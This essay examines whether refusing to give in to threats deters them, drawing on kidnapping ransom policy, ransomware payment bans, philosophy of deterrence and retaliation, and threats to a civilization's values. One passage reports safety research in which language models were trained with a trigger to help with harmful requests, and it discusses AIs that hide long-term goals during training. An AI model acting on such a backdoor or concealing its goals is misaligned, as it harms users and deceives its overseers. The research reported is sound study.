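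Jenkins suggests three reasons why refusal might fail to deter. Some kidnappers don't know the policy. Others don't believe it, and the United States has given them grounds for doubt. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing Americans held in Lebanon, while kidnappers there took more people to replace those they released. Finally, many kidnappers don't care about the policy, which Jenkins considers the most important reason. They may want money from an employer, concessions from the local government, publicity, or a shield against bombing, none of which requires Washington to pay. Some even make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can blame it for the hostage's death.

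New America compared countries using a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. The United States had 225, Italy 148, France 143 and Britain 137. The American total is hard to compare with the others because the United States has a much larger population. Britain and France make a better comparison, since they have similar populations but opposite reputations on paying ransoms. Their totals were nearly equal, but nobody knows how many British and French citizens were in places where they could have been kidnapped.

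### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Brandt and colleagues ask whether concessions lead to more kidnappings later, whereas New America asks whether kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay. A ransom could help a group expand and seize whichever foreigners it comes across, which would increase kidnapping across all nationalities and so wouldn't show up in a comparison between them. A 2015 study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, which Jenkins discusses, finds little sign that jihadists target particular nationalities but leaves open the possibility that ransoms increase kidnapping overall.

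If that is what happens, refusal has a free-rider problem. When a country refuses to pay, the hostages who die are its own, but every country whose citizens travel benefits from kidnappers having less money. A country that pays gets its own people back, while much of the harm from funding kidnappers falls on other countries.

Kidnappers also often learn who their hostages are only after taking them. In some countries, criminal gangs seize any foreigner they can and sell the hostage to a terrorist group. A state's refusal to pay cannot steer these gangs away from its citizens if they don't choose victims by nationality, but it can still influence what the buyer does next.

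Geography can also produce misleading patterns. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found continental Europeans easier to reach than Americans or Britons. A rise in kidnappings of Europeans there could therefore partly reflect who was nearby, not just a response to ransoms. A single incident can also distort a national total. The West Point study's count for Italy includes 22 people one group kidnapped together in Niger.

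Secret payments can distort all of this research. European governments usually deny paying, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a hostage's release involved a deal. In 2014 Qatar arranged the release of an American journalist, Peter Theo Curtis, from al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. Everyone involved denied that a ransom was paid, but Qatar had reportedly brokered several for Europeans. If researchers record some paid cases as refusals, they will underestimate the difference between refusing and paying. Kidnappers know more about who pays, at least in their own cases.

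I find the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping more convincing than the evidence that refusing protects a particular country's citizens. Jenkins leans the same way. In Argentina, the government's refusal to pay mostly changed whom the guerrillas kidnapped. They turned to corporate executives, whose companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

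### What happens to the hostages

The fate of hostages already taken is much less disputed. In New America's data, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Across all the groups studied, captors murdered 41 American hostages (about 18%) and 14 British hostages (about 10%), compared with about 4% of all other hostages.

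Hatred of the United States must explain some of this gap. Jihadists were fighting American and British troops for much of the period, and may have wanted revenge more than money. But France also had a bad reputation among jihadists, and its citizens fared far better. The most useful comparison is between hostages held by the same group in the same country. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but it murdered three of the four Americans, and the fourth died in captivity.

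France is a less reliable comparison over time. In 2010 President Sarkozy announced that France would pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database came after the failed raid that marked this change. Because France changed both policies at once and never stopped paying completely, these deaths are not all evidence against refusing to pay. Rescues are themselves dangerous, since about one in five attempts to free hostages from jihadists killed the hostage. In 2014 an American raid in Yemen led to the death of Pierre Korkie, a South African, hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000.

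By a rough calculation, refusing to pay leaves more hostages dead or captive than paying would, even at Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate of deterrence. If jihadists treat 100 hostages as they treated Americans, 75 will die or remain in captivity. Suppose that paying would have led to 87% more kidnappings, but that jihadists would have treated the hostages as they treated other Europeans. Then there would be 187 hostages, of whom about 36 would die or remain in captivity. Refusing would leave fewer people dead or captive only if paying would have nearly quadrupled the number of kidnappings.

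This comparison is too favourable to paying. It attributes the whole gap in survival to policy, though some of those 75 would have died even if Washington had offered money. It assumes that kidnapping rises only once, and it leaves out both the ordeal of the 87 additional hostages and what the ransoms pay for. Jenkins notes that Uruguay's guerrillas had to rob about 30 banks to raise $1 million, which Argentina's could get from one kidnapping. New America argues that kidnapping Westerners was a minor source of income for ISIS, though it accepts that terrorist groups have received large sums this way. Refusal may still be the better policy, but deterrence alone doesn't obviously justify it.

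Jenkins gives reasons for refusing that have little to do with deterrence. Releasing prisoners undermines the courts, and a government that changes its policies to free hostages lets kidnappers set policy. A target might therefore have good reason to refuse even if refusing did not reduce the number of threats.

### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is software that locks or steals an organization's data so that criminals can demand money for restoring it or keeping it private. Governments have recently begun to extend refusal policies to ransomware by forbidding victims to pay.

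North Carolina was the first American state to prohibit public bodies from paying ransoms, and Florida followed in July 2022. According to StateScoop, a news site covering state government, North Carolina's law includes schools and the state university, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions but requires agencies to report attacks within 12 hours. In North Carolina, a state task force travels to the victim and helps it recover instead of negotiating, according to the magazine Government Technology. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) describes how other states had trouble passing similar laws because experts objected. There seems to be no official evaluation of whether either ban reduced attacks, though a before-and-after comparison with neighbouring states might have been informative.

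Britain plans a much larger ban, which is not yet law. In July 2025 the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reported that 72% of respondents to a public consultation favoured a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, and that 60% thought it would deter attacks on them. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages reflect what interested people expect, not whether the ban would work. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office (2026), in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, confirmed that the government would go ahead with the ban through its National Security Bill.

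The UK government has dropped a proposal to make other victims tell officials before paying, which would have given the government a chance to stop them (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Under the new plan, medium and large organizations must report an attack within 72 hours, but officials will learn about a payment only after the victim has made it.

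The case for the ban depends on attackers learning that certain victims never pay. In its *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), the Home Office expects attacks to continue until attackers learn this, and recovery to cost more in the meantime. It estimates the measurable cost of the targeted ban at £2.1 million over ten years, but this excludes the cost of recovering from attacks without paying. It puts no monetary value on the benefits because criminals' behaviour is too uncertain.

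Attackers may not learn quickly, because the government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but, for security reasons, won't publish a full list. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and received no answer. The Home Office's rough estimates are that the ban would cover about 39,000 organizations, or 1.5% of the total, and that around 22% of victims pay. If attackers chose victims at random and didn't know who was barred from paying, the ban would lower their expected payment rate from 22% to about 21.7%.

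The real effect should be larger than this, since attackers can recognize a hospital or a council, and the organizations on the list are probably more valuable targets than average. But the Home Office also argues that attackers are unlikely to move on to other sectors, because most attacks are opportunistic. This weakens the argument for the ban, because if attackers don't choose victims by sector, the ban won't steer them away from hospitals either.

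On average, refusing a ransomware demand may be cheaper than it looks. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which organizations that paid had total costs, excluding the ransom, of $5.06 million, compared with $5.17 million for those that did not. Much of the damage has already happened by the time the demand arrives, and paying does not undo it. In such cases a ban would mostly prevent victims from paying more in ransom than they would save.

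An average of this kind is a poor guide to the worst cases. In 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs pathology services for London hospitals, led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Several respondents to the British consultation asked for exceptions where refusing to pay would have severe consequences, citing hospitals and schools. But exempting the victims who would suffer most would also give attackers a reason to target them.

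### From a state to a civilization

States usually face small threats from many people. A government that refuses to pay can hope that later kidnappers will hear about it, and it will survive to benefit if they do. The Khartoum hostage-taking was a disaster for the people in the building, but it did not endanger the United States. A civilization might instead face a single rival able to threaten a large part of everything it values. It would then have little opportunity to build a reputation for refusing, and its first refusal might leave it destroyed or too damaged to benefit from that reputation.

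Refusing to give in may, however, deter threats against a civilization better than the record of hostage-taking suggests. Kidnappers are often badly informed, while a sophisticated rival might examine a civilization's decision procedures closely enough to know that it would refuse. That knowledge would not help against threateners who have other reasons to carry out a threat, such as impressing an audience, and Jenkins worries most about these.

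Jenkins trusts catching kidnappers more than any other remedy. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom remains uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. This supports Christiano's point that the stronger party can often disarm the weaker one, but only where police can reach the threatener. Many of the criminals who attack British computers live in Russia, and a rival acting inside its own territory would be just as hard to reach. Ransomware is therefore the closer comparison for disvalue that is easy to create, although governments know far less about how well refusing to pay works against it.

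A civilization would also have to decide who is bound by its policy. Argentina's government refused to pay, but companies paid, so the kidnappers targeted them. If a civilization contains many groups that want to prevent the same suffering, a rival needs to find only one that will give in to its threats. A ban on private payments might prevent this, but Italy's experience suggests that people desperate to pay will look for ways around it.

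When a state refuses to pay a ransom, the people harmed can at least object. After ISIS killed its American hostages, some of their families publicly criticized the government's handling of the cases, and Obama changed hostage policy in 2015 partly in response. If a rival created beings only so that it could threaten to harm them, those beings would have no relatives to speak for them, and a civilization that refused to pay might never hear a complaint.

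## Becoming willing to retaliate

Kidnappers who get no ransom lose only what the kidnapping cost them. A target can increase this loss by retaliating whenever they carry out a threat. Suppose the target in the standard example answers an executed threat by destroying $5,000 of the threatener's money, at a cost to itself of $500. The threatener then loses $5,500 each time the target refuses, so it breaks even only if the target yields about 85% of the time, up from a third without retaliation.

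In theory, being willing to retaliate is much better than refusing without retaliating. A target that would retaliate can yield 84% of the time and still be unprofitable to threaten. If a badly informed threatener tries anyway, that target expects to lose $2,520, compared with $7,030 for one that never retaliates and yields 33% of the time. Retaliation helps most when the harm is cheap to inflict. When the button costs only $5 to press, a target that never retaliates has to refuse almost every time, but one that would destroy $5,000 in return can yield 83% of the time.

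Striking back costs the target $500 and recovers nothing. After the threatener has pressed the button, the target has no more reason to retaliate than the threatener had to press it, so a rival that realizes this will not fear retaliation. One proposed remedy is for the target to become an agent that would retaliate anyway, either because it wants revenge or because it no longer decides by weighing consequences.

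### The robber and the drug

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a robber who says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens a safe containing gold. If the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them describing his car to the police. If he refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man remembers reading Schelling and swallows a drug that makes him briefly and obviously insane. He says that he loves his children and would therefore like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is in no state to write down the car's number plate.

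Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but that the man's behaviour on the drug is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) answers by changing the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man still beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts now achieve nothing, so only taking the drug was rational.

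Several features of the story make the drug safer than a change of values would be. The robber has not bound himself to shoot. If he had, the drug would have led to the children's deaths. The robber can see that the drug has worked, and it soon wears off. The man has no gun, so he can do only limited damage while it lasts. A civilization that made itself vengeful would need to keep its weapons and stay vengeful for as long as it had rivals.

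### Kavka's paradoxes

The moral side of the problem comes from nuclear deterrence. Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, defines a *special deterrent situation* by four beliefs that the defender holds correctly and with good reason:

- It probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
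- The harm it threatens is very large, but not much larger than the harm of the offence.
- If the offence happened anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

His example is a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage.

Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. If the intention lowers the chance to 1%, the expected number is 2 million, including the victims of retaliation. Forming the intention therefore looks right, even though acting on it after an attack would kill 100 million people and save nobody. When retaliation is as deadly as the attack, the intention saves lives on average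 only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than half.

Kavka infers that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts a principle so widely accepted that philosophers rarely defend it. A man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again seems hardly better if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is unusual because it influences other people whether or not anyone acts on it, and nobody acts on it if it succeeds. Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but doesn't count the wrongful intention among them.

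Another problem is that a good and rational defender can't form the intention to retaliate. It knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to, and making a vow doesn't change those reasons. Strategists had suggested handing the decision to somebody known to be vengeful, or to a machine. Kavka adds that the defender could hand it to its own future self, by entering something like a re-education programme and hoping to come out caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. He concludes that a good agent may sometimes be right to corrupt itself.

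Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice their moral integrity, since a justified sacrifice would preserve it. Kavka answers that someone can act rightly in starting a process that later makes them a worse person. He responds to the objection that bluffing is easier by saying that the defender can do both, and keep bluffing if the attempt at self-corruption fails. He accepts that bluffing is usually promising, so real cases that call for self-corruption are probably rare. They might be more common for a civilization whose rival could inspect how it makes decisions.

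Kavka's argument also applies to a defender that is already partly corrupt. If its vengefulness prevents an attack, reforming may be wrong. A civilization still working out its values could discover that its desire for revenge was a mistake and then have a moral reason not to correct it.

### Whether retaliating could be rational

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, also from 1984, Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing that retaliation itself would be rational. Duncan MacIntosh (1991) sets out Gauthier's reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized*. Intending to retaliate is rational because it has the best expected results, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Retaliation must therefore be rational too, even when it only does harm, because an act is rational if the disposition behind it is rational.

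The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are two acts, which people can judge separately. In a true case of Kavka's kind, the defender should form the intention but should not act on it. Unfortunately, forming the intention may cause the retaliation. Lewis says much the same about the people who stand ready to launch the missiles. They protect their country and are also prepared to commit a massacre that would achieve nothing, and he sees no need to combine these facts into a single verdict on them.

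The idea that a justified threat also justifies carrying it out causes problems in law too. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Claire Finkelstein, 1999) discusses Larry Alexander's argument that if it is legitimate to build a machine that punishes wrongdoers automatically, it is also legitimate to inflict the same punishment by hand, provided the wrongdoers had notice. Alexander accepts that a town could therefore set up a machine gun to fire on anyone who trespassed on the courthouse lawn, as long as it publicized the gun.

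In Parfit's counterexample, two people are on a desert island. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to set it off. The slave manages to become someone who always ignores threats, and the bomber can see this. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave hands over a coconut. Gauthier's early view implies that the slave should refuse and die. He accepted this at first, but later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse.

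Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved the slave's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was a good idea, but acting on it now would still be absurd. He suggests that Gauthier should instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is an advantage. That rule gives little support to retaliation, because the willingness to retaliate has usually stopped being useful once deterrence has failed.

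In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of his earlier defence. He compared threats with assurances. A farmer who sincerely promises to help with a neighbour's harvest gets help with his own, and after keeping the promise he is still better off than if he had never made it. But someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier concluded that carrying out a single threat of this kind is normally irrational, and that a rational person therefore can't sincerely make one.

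He made an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money in one price war and still be ahead because of all the price cuts it has deterred. But the policy can't include what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would do the threatener more harm if carried out than the whole policy could do it good. If a policy of retaliation has saved a target $5,000, that saving can justify spending $500 to strike back, but not $10,000. A civilization that could deter its rival only by preparing to destroy both of them would be making an apocalyptic threat. Finkelstein reports that Gauthier later stopped defending even policies, because the first threat might fail before the policy had brought any benefit.

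MacIntosh proposes changing the preferences instead. He thinks cases like Kavka's show that it can be irrational to keep one's current preferences. If the defender comes to want retaliation, both intending it and carrying it out serve its new preferences. This keeps the principle that rational agents do whatever best serves their preferences, but MacIntosh thinks decision theory would need an overhaul to include rules for what to prefer. Lewis had anticipated something like this in a footnote. If someone has an implanted desire that clashes with everything else they want, acting on it satisfies that desire but doesn't serve their desires as a whole. To avoid the clash, a civilization would have to change many of its other values too.

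### Retaliation that serves a purpose

Lewis thought real nuclear deterrence did not require any of this. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of the country was left, which enemy weapons remained unfired, or whether a limited response might stop the war. A counterattack might be useless or might be the only way to save anyone. Intending to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it would be right is not paradoxical. Lewis considered this intention frightening enough to deter, because even a counterattack aimed only at weapons would do enormous damage, and the enemy could not be sure the response would stop there.

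Retaliation that a civilization already has other reasons to carry out is the most attractive version, because it doesn't require changing the civilization's values. Police, for example, have reasons to arrest kidnappers besides hurting them. Likewise, a majority doesn't need to want revenge for others to believe it would disarm anyone who carried out a threat. However, this argument relies heavily on uncertainty. A rival that could read the civilization's plans would know exactly where the response would stop. If the rival could also ensure that disarming it afterwards would achieve nothing, only an intention to retaliate even when it's useless could deter it.

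How bad useless retaliation would be depends on who suffers. Lewis objected that most victims of an American strike would be subjects of the Soviet government, not its supporters. If a rival wants only paperclips, destroying its paperclips wastes resources but need not hurt anyone, so the conclusive moral reason against retaliation may not apply. But the civilization has to be able to destroy something the rival minds losing, and an engineered disease, as in Christiano's example, would not do that.

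### A taste for punishing low offers

Economists have asked whether a willingness to harm oneself to punish others could arise without anyone planning it. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the usual method in 1992 and applied it to people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In this method, people act on their preferences, which may include a desire for fairness or revenge, but the preferences that spread are those whose owners end up with the most money.

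In an ultimatum game over $100, played in whole dollars, a responder who cares only about money accepts $1. A second responder values an offer at the money she gets minus however much more the proposer gets. An offer of $33 is worth 33 − (67 − 33) = −$1 to her, so she would reject it, leaving both with nothing. An offer of $34 is worth $2 to her, so she accepts it. A proposer who knows this offers her $34. She never has to reject an offer, and she earns $33 more than the first responder.

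If proposers can't see which responders have the taste, they have to make everyone the same offer. An offer of $34 is always accepted and leaves the proposer with $66. An offer of $1 leaves the proposer with $99, but only if the responder lacks the taste, so it earns the proposer more on average when fewer than a third of responders have it.

| What proposers can see | Earnings without the taste | Earnings with the taste |
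|---|---|---|
| Which responders have it | $1 | $34 |
| Nothing, and fewer than a third have it | $1 | $0 |
| Nothing, and more than a third have it | $34 | $34 |

When the taste is hidden, it never helps the person who has it. If it is common, it raises everyone's offers equally, and those who have it lose money by rejecting the low offers that proposers make by mistake. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, and later both with Eddie Dekel (2007), found more generally that the advantage of such preferences depends on others being able to see them.

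In this game, a responder can benefit from the taste even if proposers rarely recognize it. Suppose few responders have the taste, and proposers offer $1 whenever they fail to recognize it. A responder with the taste does better than one without it if proposers recognize it more than one time in 34, because rejecting the low offer costs her only a dollar. A target of threats has to be recognized much more often. In the standard example, a target that always refuses and strikes back loses $10,500 when a threatener fails to see this, compared with $1,000 for paying. It does better than a target that always pays only if more than nine threateners in ten recognize it. Even the target that yields 84% of the time needs about six in ten to recognize it.

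The same taste can be a handicap in other games. In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Güth and Napel (2006) study people who play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. A dislike of unequal shares can win a responder better offers, but a dictator who dislikes being ahead gives money away and gets nothing in return. *Reciprocity* studies a similar mixture of games and finds that people who can't adjust their social preferences to each game develop a strong preference for repaying fair and unfair treatment in kind.

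### From revenge to spite

The responder who turns down $33 cares about who has more rather than who behaved badly. She would pay $1 to destroy anything over $2 belonging to someone richer, even if that person had never made her an offer. The simplest preference that improves her bargaining position is therefore a form of *spite*, a willingness to pay to make others worse off when they have done nothing wrong. A preference for answering unfair treatment in kind avoids this, but it requires her to recognize unfair treatment. A punisher whose standard of fairness is mistaken, or merely different, can look spiteful to everyone else, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two AIs that go to war over different bargaining solutions.

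A reputation for carrying out threats can also be used to exploit others, as well as for defence. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines people who can't deceive one another. One of them becomes a reliable threat-fulfiller, perhaps only to protect himself from aggression. He would then be tempted to demand the largest share of every joint project, or to make slaves of the others by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit thinks people in this situation would probably do best to become trustworthy and to ignore threats. Ignoring threats doesn't give someone a similar power to exploit others.

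If a vengeful civilization became spiteful, it would not be peaceful even if its rivals no longer had a reason to threaten it. Refusing to give in to its threats would not deter it, because it would gain from causing harm either way. It might also see no reason to change back, since it would now value the harm it caused.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to keep such motives out of AI systems, including those whose developers have failed to give them the right goals. In *Plan B*, a talk about work at the center, Julian Stastny (2025) focuses on preventing spiteful and sadistic goals. He argues that developers might manage this even if they can't fully align an AI. An AI that behaves well in training only to serve some hidden long-term goal would behave equally well whether it wanted only paperclips or also wanted to harm others. Developers may therefore be able to influence whether it wants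 to harm others. Stastny stresses that he is very uncertain which properties would be best to instil.

His experiments tested whether training can change bad behaviour it doesn't directly target. In an early one, he trained GPT-3.5 to write "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a prompt contained a trigger, and then trained it to answer ordinary prompts in lower case. When he restored the trigger, the model sometimes wrote "meow meow meow" instead. In one version it did so about half the time, although no one had trained it to. In other versions, the second round of training removed the response to the trigger altogether.

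The main experiment used three open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to give useful help with harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb, but only when the trigger was present. Then, without the trigger, they trained the models to rank refusal above useless help, and useless help above useful help. When the trigger returned, the models gave far less useful help with harmful requests, whereas ordinary training to refuse had barely changed their behaviour. The new training also made the models refuse less often in general, though the extra answers were rarely useful. Stastny also expected a cruder method, which mixed in refusals written in German, to work well, because language models change a lot when trained on text they would rarely produce. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the ranking.

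None of these experiments measured spite, but they suggest that training can change how a model behaves in situations the training didn't include. Such changes could also be harmful. For example, an AI trained to punish threateners might become more willing to harm people who had threatened no one.

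## The moral cost of letting adversaries influence reflection

A civilization that makes itself vengeful or indifferent because of what a rival might do has let that rival help decide what it values. How bad this is depends on how a civilization ought to settle its values. Several writers argue that it should take its time doing so before it takes large, irreversible actions based on them.

### Working out values first

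Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what a superintelligent AI should do for people who can't yet say what they want. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he understood his situation better. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that most of them would share.

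In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. The AI works out that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it does not count the murder as part of his volition. The AI might likewise discount a desire for revenge that a civilization had cultivated as a deterrent.

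Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace. He expects future people to look back on one of today's ordinary practices as we look back on slavery, and lists keeping chimpanzees in cages as a candidate. Since the programmers can't know which practice it will be, he wants the first version of the system to avoid any step that later versions couldn't reverse.

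The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, in which people would do most of this work themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), MacAskill suggests first reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled other stars. He thinks we are probably making moral mistakes as bad as Aristotle's defense of slavery, since Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

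In another interview, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill says that AI systems could supply arguments but should leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one example of the broader aim of reaching a state from which society can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

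The long reflection requires a civilization safe enough to take its time. Stocker objects in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that becoming safe may require decisions the reflection was supposed to consider, such as whether to give one political authority a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, thinks that careful and compassionate people will probably avoid most of the worst outcomes if they end up in control. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return without such people in control.

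### Whether reflection has a right answer

Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* questions whether there is anything definite for such a process to find. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, and who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons the present Joe can't understand. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would say afterward that it had opened their eyes. If nothing is valuable independently of what people would come to value, there may be no fact about which judgment is right.

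This could weaken the complaint that threats distort a civilization's values. If reflection had no single endpoint without the rival's influence, it's hard to say what the rival has distorted. Carlsmith mentions a possible test, which is to be suspicious of any influence that would have worked whatever it promoted. Pressure from threats seems to fail this test, because it pushes a civilization to stop caring about anything that is easy to attack, whether that is pain, friendship or platinum spheres. But Carlsmith points out that people come to love their home town in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

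A civilization can reject some influences without a complete theory of reflection. Carlsmith allows that many possible versions of a person might agree about some things even if they disagree about others. They might all reject a process that gives extra weight to whoever is best at hurting them.

Yudkowsky's procedure also needs some such restriction, because it takes account of what people wish they were like. Kidnappers might make a father wish that he loved his children less. If an AI removed his love because of that wish, as it discounted Fred's hatred, it would help the kidnappers reshape him. Fred wants to lose his hatred because he thinks it is bad, whereas the father wants to lose his love only because the kidnappers are using it against him.

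### The wrong kind of reason

Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they tried to define value. On one kind of account, something is valuable if there are reasons to favour it, for example by admiring or wanting it. But if an evil demon will punish everyone who doesn't admire him, people have an excellent reason to admire him, even though the threat makes him no more admirable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. The paper's abstract also mentions the reverse case, in which people have reasons not to favour something valuable. A civilization is in that position when threats make it safer not to care about some kind of suffering.

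Pamela Hieronymi's 2005 paper *The Wrong Kind of Reason* explains the difference in terms of the question a person settles by holding an attitude. Someone who believes it will rain has settled whether it will rain, but a bribe for believing it bears only on whether the belief would be useful. Similarly, whether a program's suffering is bad depends on facts about the program, such as what it feels and whether it can feel anything. A rival's ability to run the program for $5 shows only that it would be convenient not to mind the suffering.

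Parfit distinguished *object-given* reasons, which come from the thing an attitude is about, from *state-given* reasons, which come from the benefits of having the attitude. He thought that supposed state-given reasons were really reasons to want the attitude and to try to acquire it. Ingmar Persson defends this view against Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen. Heuer's *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* notes that philosophers apply the same distinction to beliefs and intentions, which fits Kavka's claim that a good defender can't simply decide to intend useless retaliation.

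If Parfit and Persson are right, disvalue that is easy to produce can give a civilization a reason to act, for example by educating its children to be less concerned about it. The civilization should judge such an action as it would any other defence measure, and count the harm to the beings affected against it. How easily those beings can be harmed should play no part in a debate about whether they matter.

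In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives another argument for keeping these questions apart. He supposes that Satan rules the universe and knows which theory of rationality is true. Satan can't change which theory is true, but he can make believing it turn out badly by the theory's own standards. So the bad effects of believing a theory can't show that it is false. If they could, a rival could refute any moral view just by punishing the people who held it.

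Seeing nothing bad about a program's suffering is different from wishing to see nothing bad about it, because someone who wishes this still minds the suffering. People can recognize this difference even if they think that values are only what people would endorse after reflection, and that there is therefore no truth here for the rival to obscure.

### How a rival could steer what survives

If a civilization drops the concerns that are easiest to exploit, its eventual values will depend partly on what technology its rivals develop. The same would be true if it gave less weight to harms that are easy to cause. A rival could even develop a particular technology to make the civilization drop a particular concern.

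It might have good reasons to want a concern gone. In the standard example, the threatener wants only the ransom. But suppose a rival would like to run programs that suffer for its own purposes, and the civilization's objections stand in its way. If the civilization stopped caring, the rival would gain a benefit *G*, even if it never received a ransom. Let *r* be the chance that carrying out a threat brings this change about. Against a target that never yields, the threat is then worth making when

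*rG* > *c*.

If *c* is $500 and *G* is $10,000, a 5% chance is enough to break even. A refusal policy deters threateners by ensuring they gain nothing, so a civilization that refuses to pay but will change its values under pressure still leaves them something to gain.

The long reflection would be easy to influence in this way, because 10 billion people can't debate in secret. A rival could watch which conclusions were gaining support and make threats before people had settled on them. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the starting point of his procedure. He imagines terrorists and an atheist programmer advising each other on how to build an AI, when neither side can tell the other to adopt its views. The best advice each can give is to consult everyone and leave room to correct mistakes. But if threats can change the result, each side also has a reason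 to build up its ability to make them.

### Who loses protection

A civilization that reduced its exposure to threats by dropping the concerns that were easiest to exploit would tend to stop caring about the weak while still caring about the strong. Rich and well-armed people can defend themselves, which makes threats against them harder to carry out. Animals and digital minds mostly can't defend themselves, so they are the beings a civilization would be most tempted to stop caring about.

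Animals and digital minds would also find it hard to win back people's concern once it was lost. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that many groups gained better treatment by protesting, striking and organizing on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers might even design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy their servitude, which could still be bad. Such beings depend mostly on the concern of others for protection.

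Digital minds can benefit even if only a small minority cares about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people care little about digital minds but could treat them better at low cost. The few who do care could pay the others to treat them better. If that minority stopped caring because somebody might exploit its concern, digital minds would lose the only people willing to pay on their behalf, even in the many cases where nobody was making a threat.

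### Why a credible change is hard to undo

A change of values deters a rival only if the rival expects it to last. Suppose the target in the standard example stops minding the harm but would pay any demand if it started minding again. A threat demanding $1,000 is worth making if the rival thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the target will change back when it sees the harm approaching. For a demand close to the full $10,000, the break-even chance is only about 5%, so the target has to convince the rival that it is at least 95% likely never to change back. A patient rival may also wait, so the change would have to last long after the immediate danger had passed.

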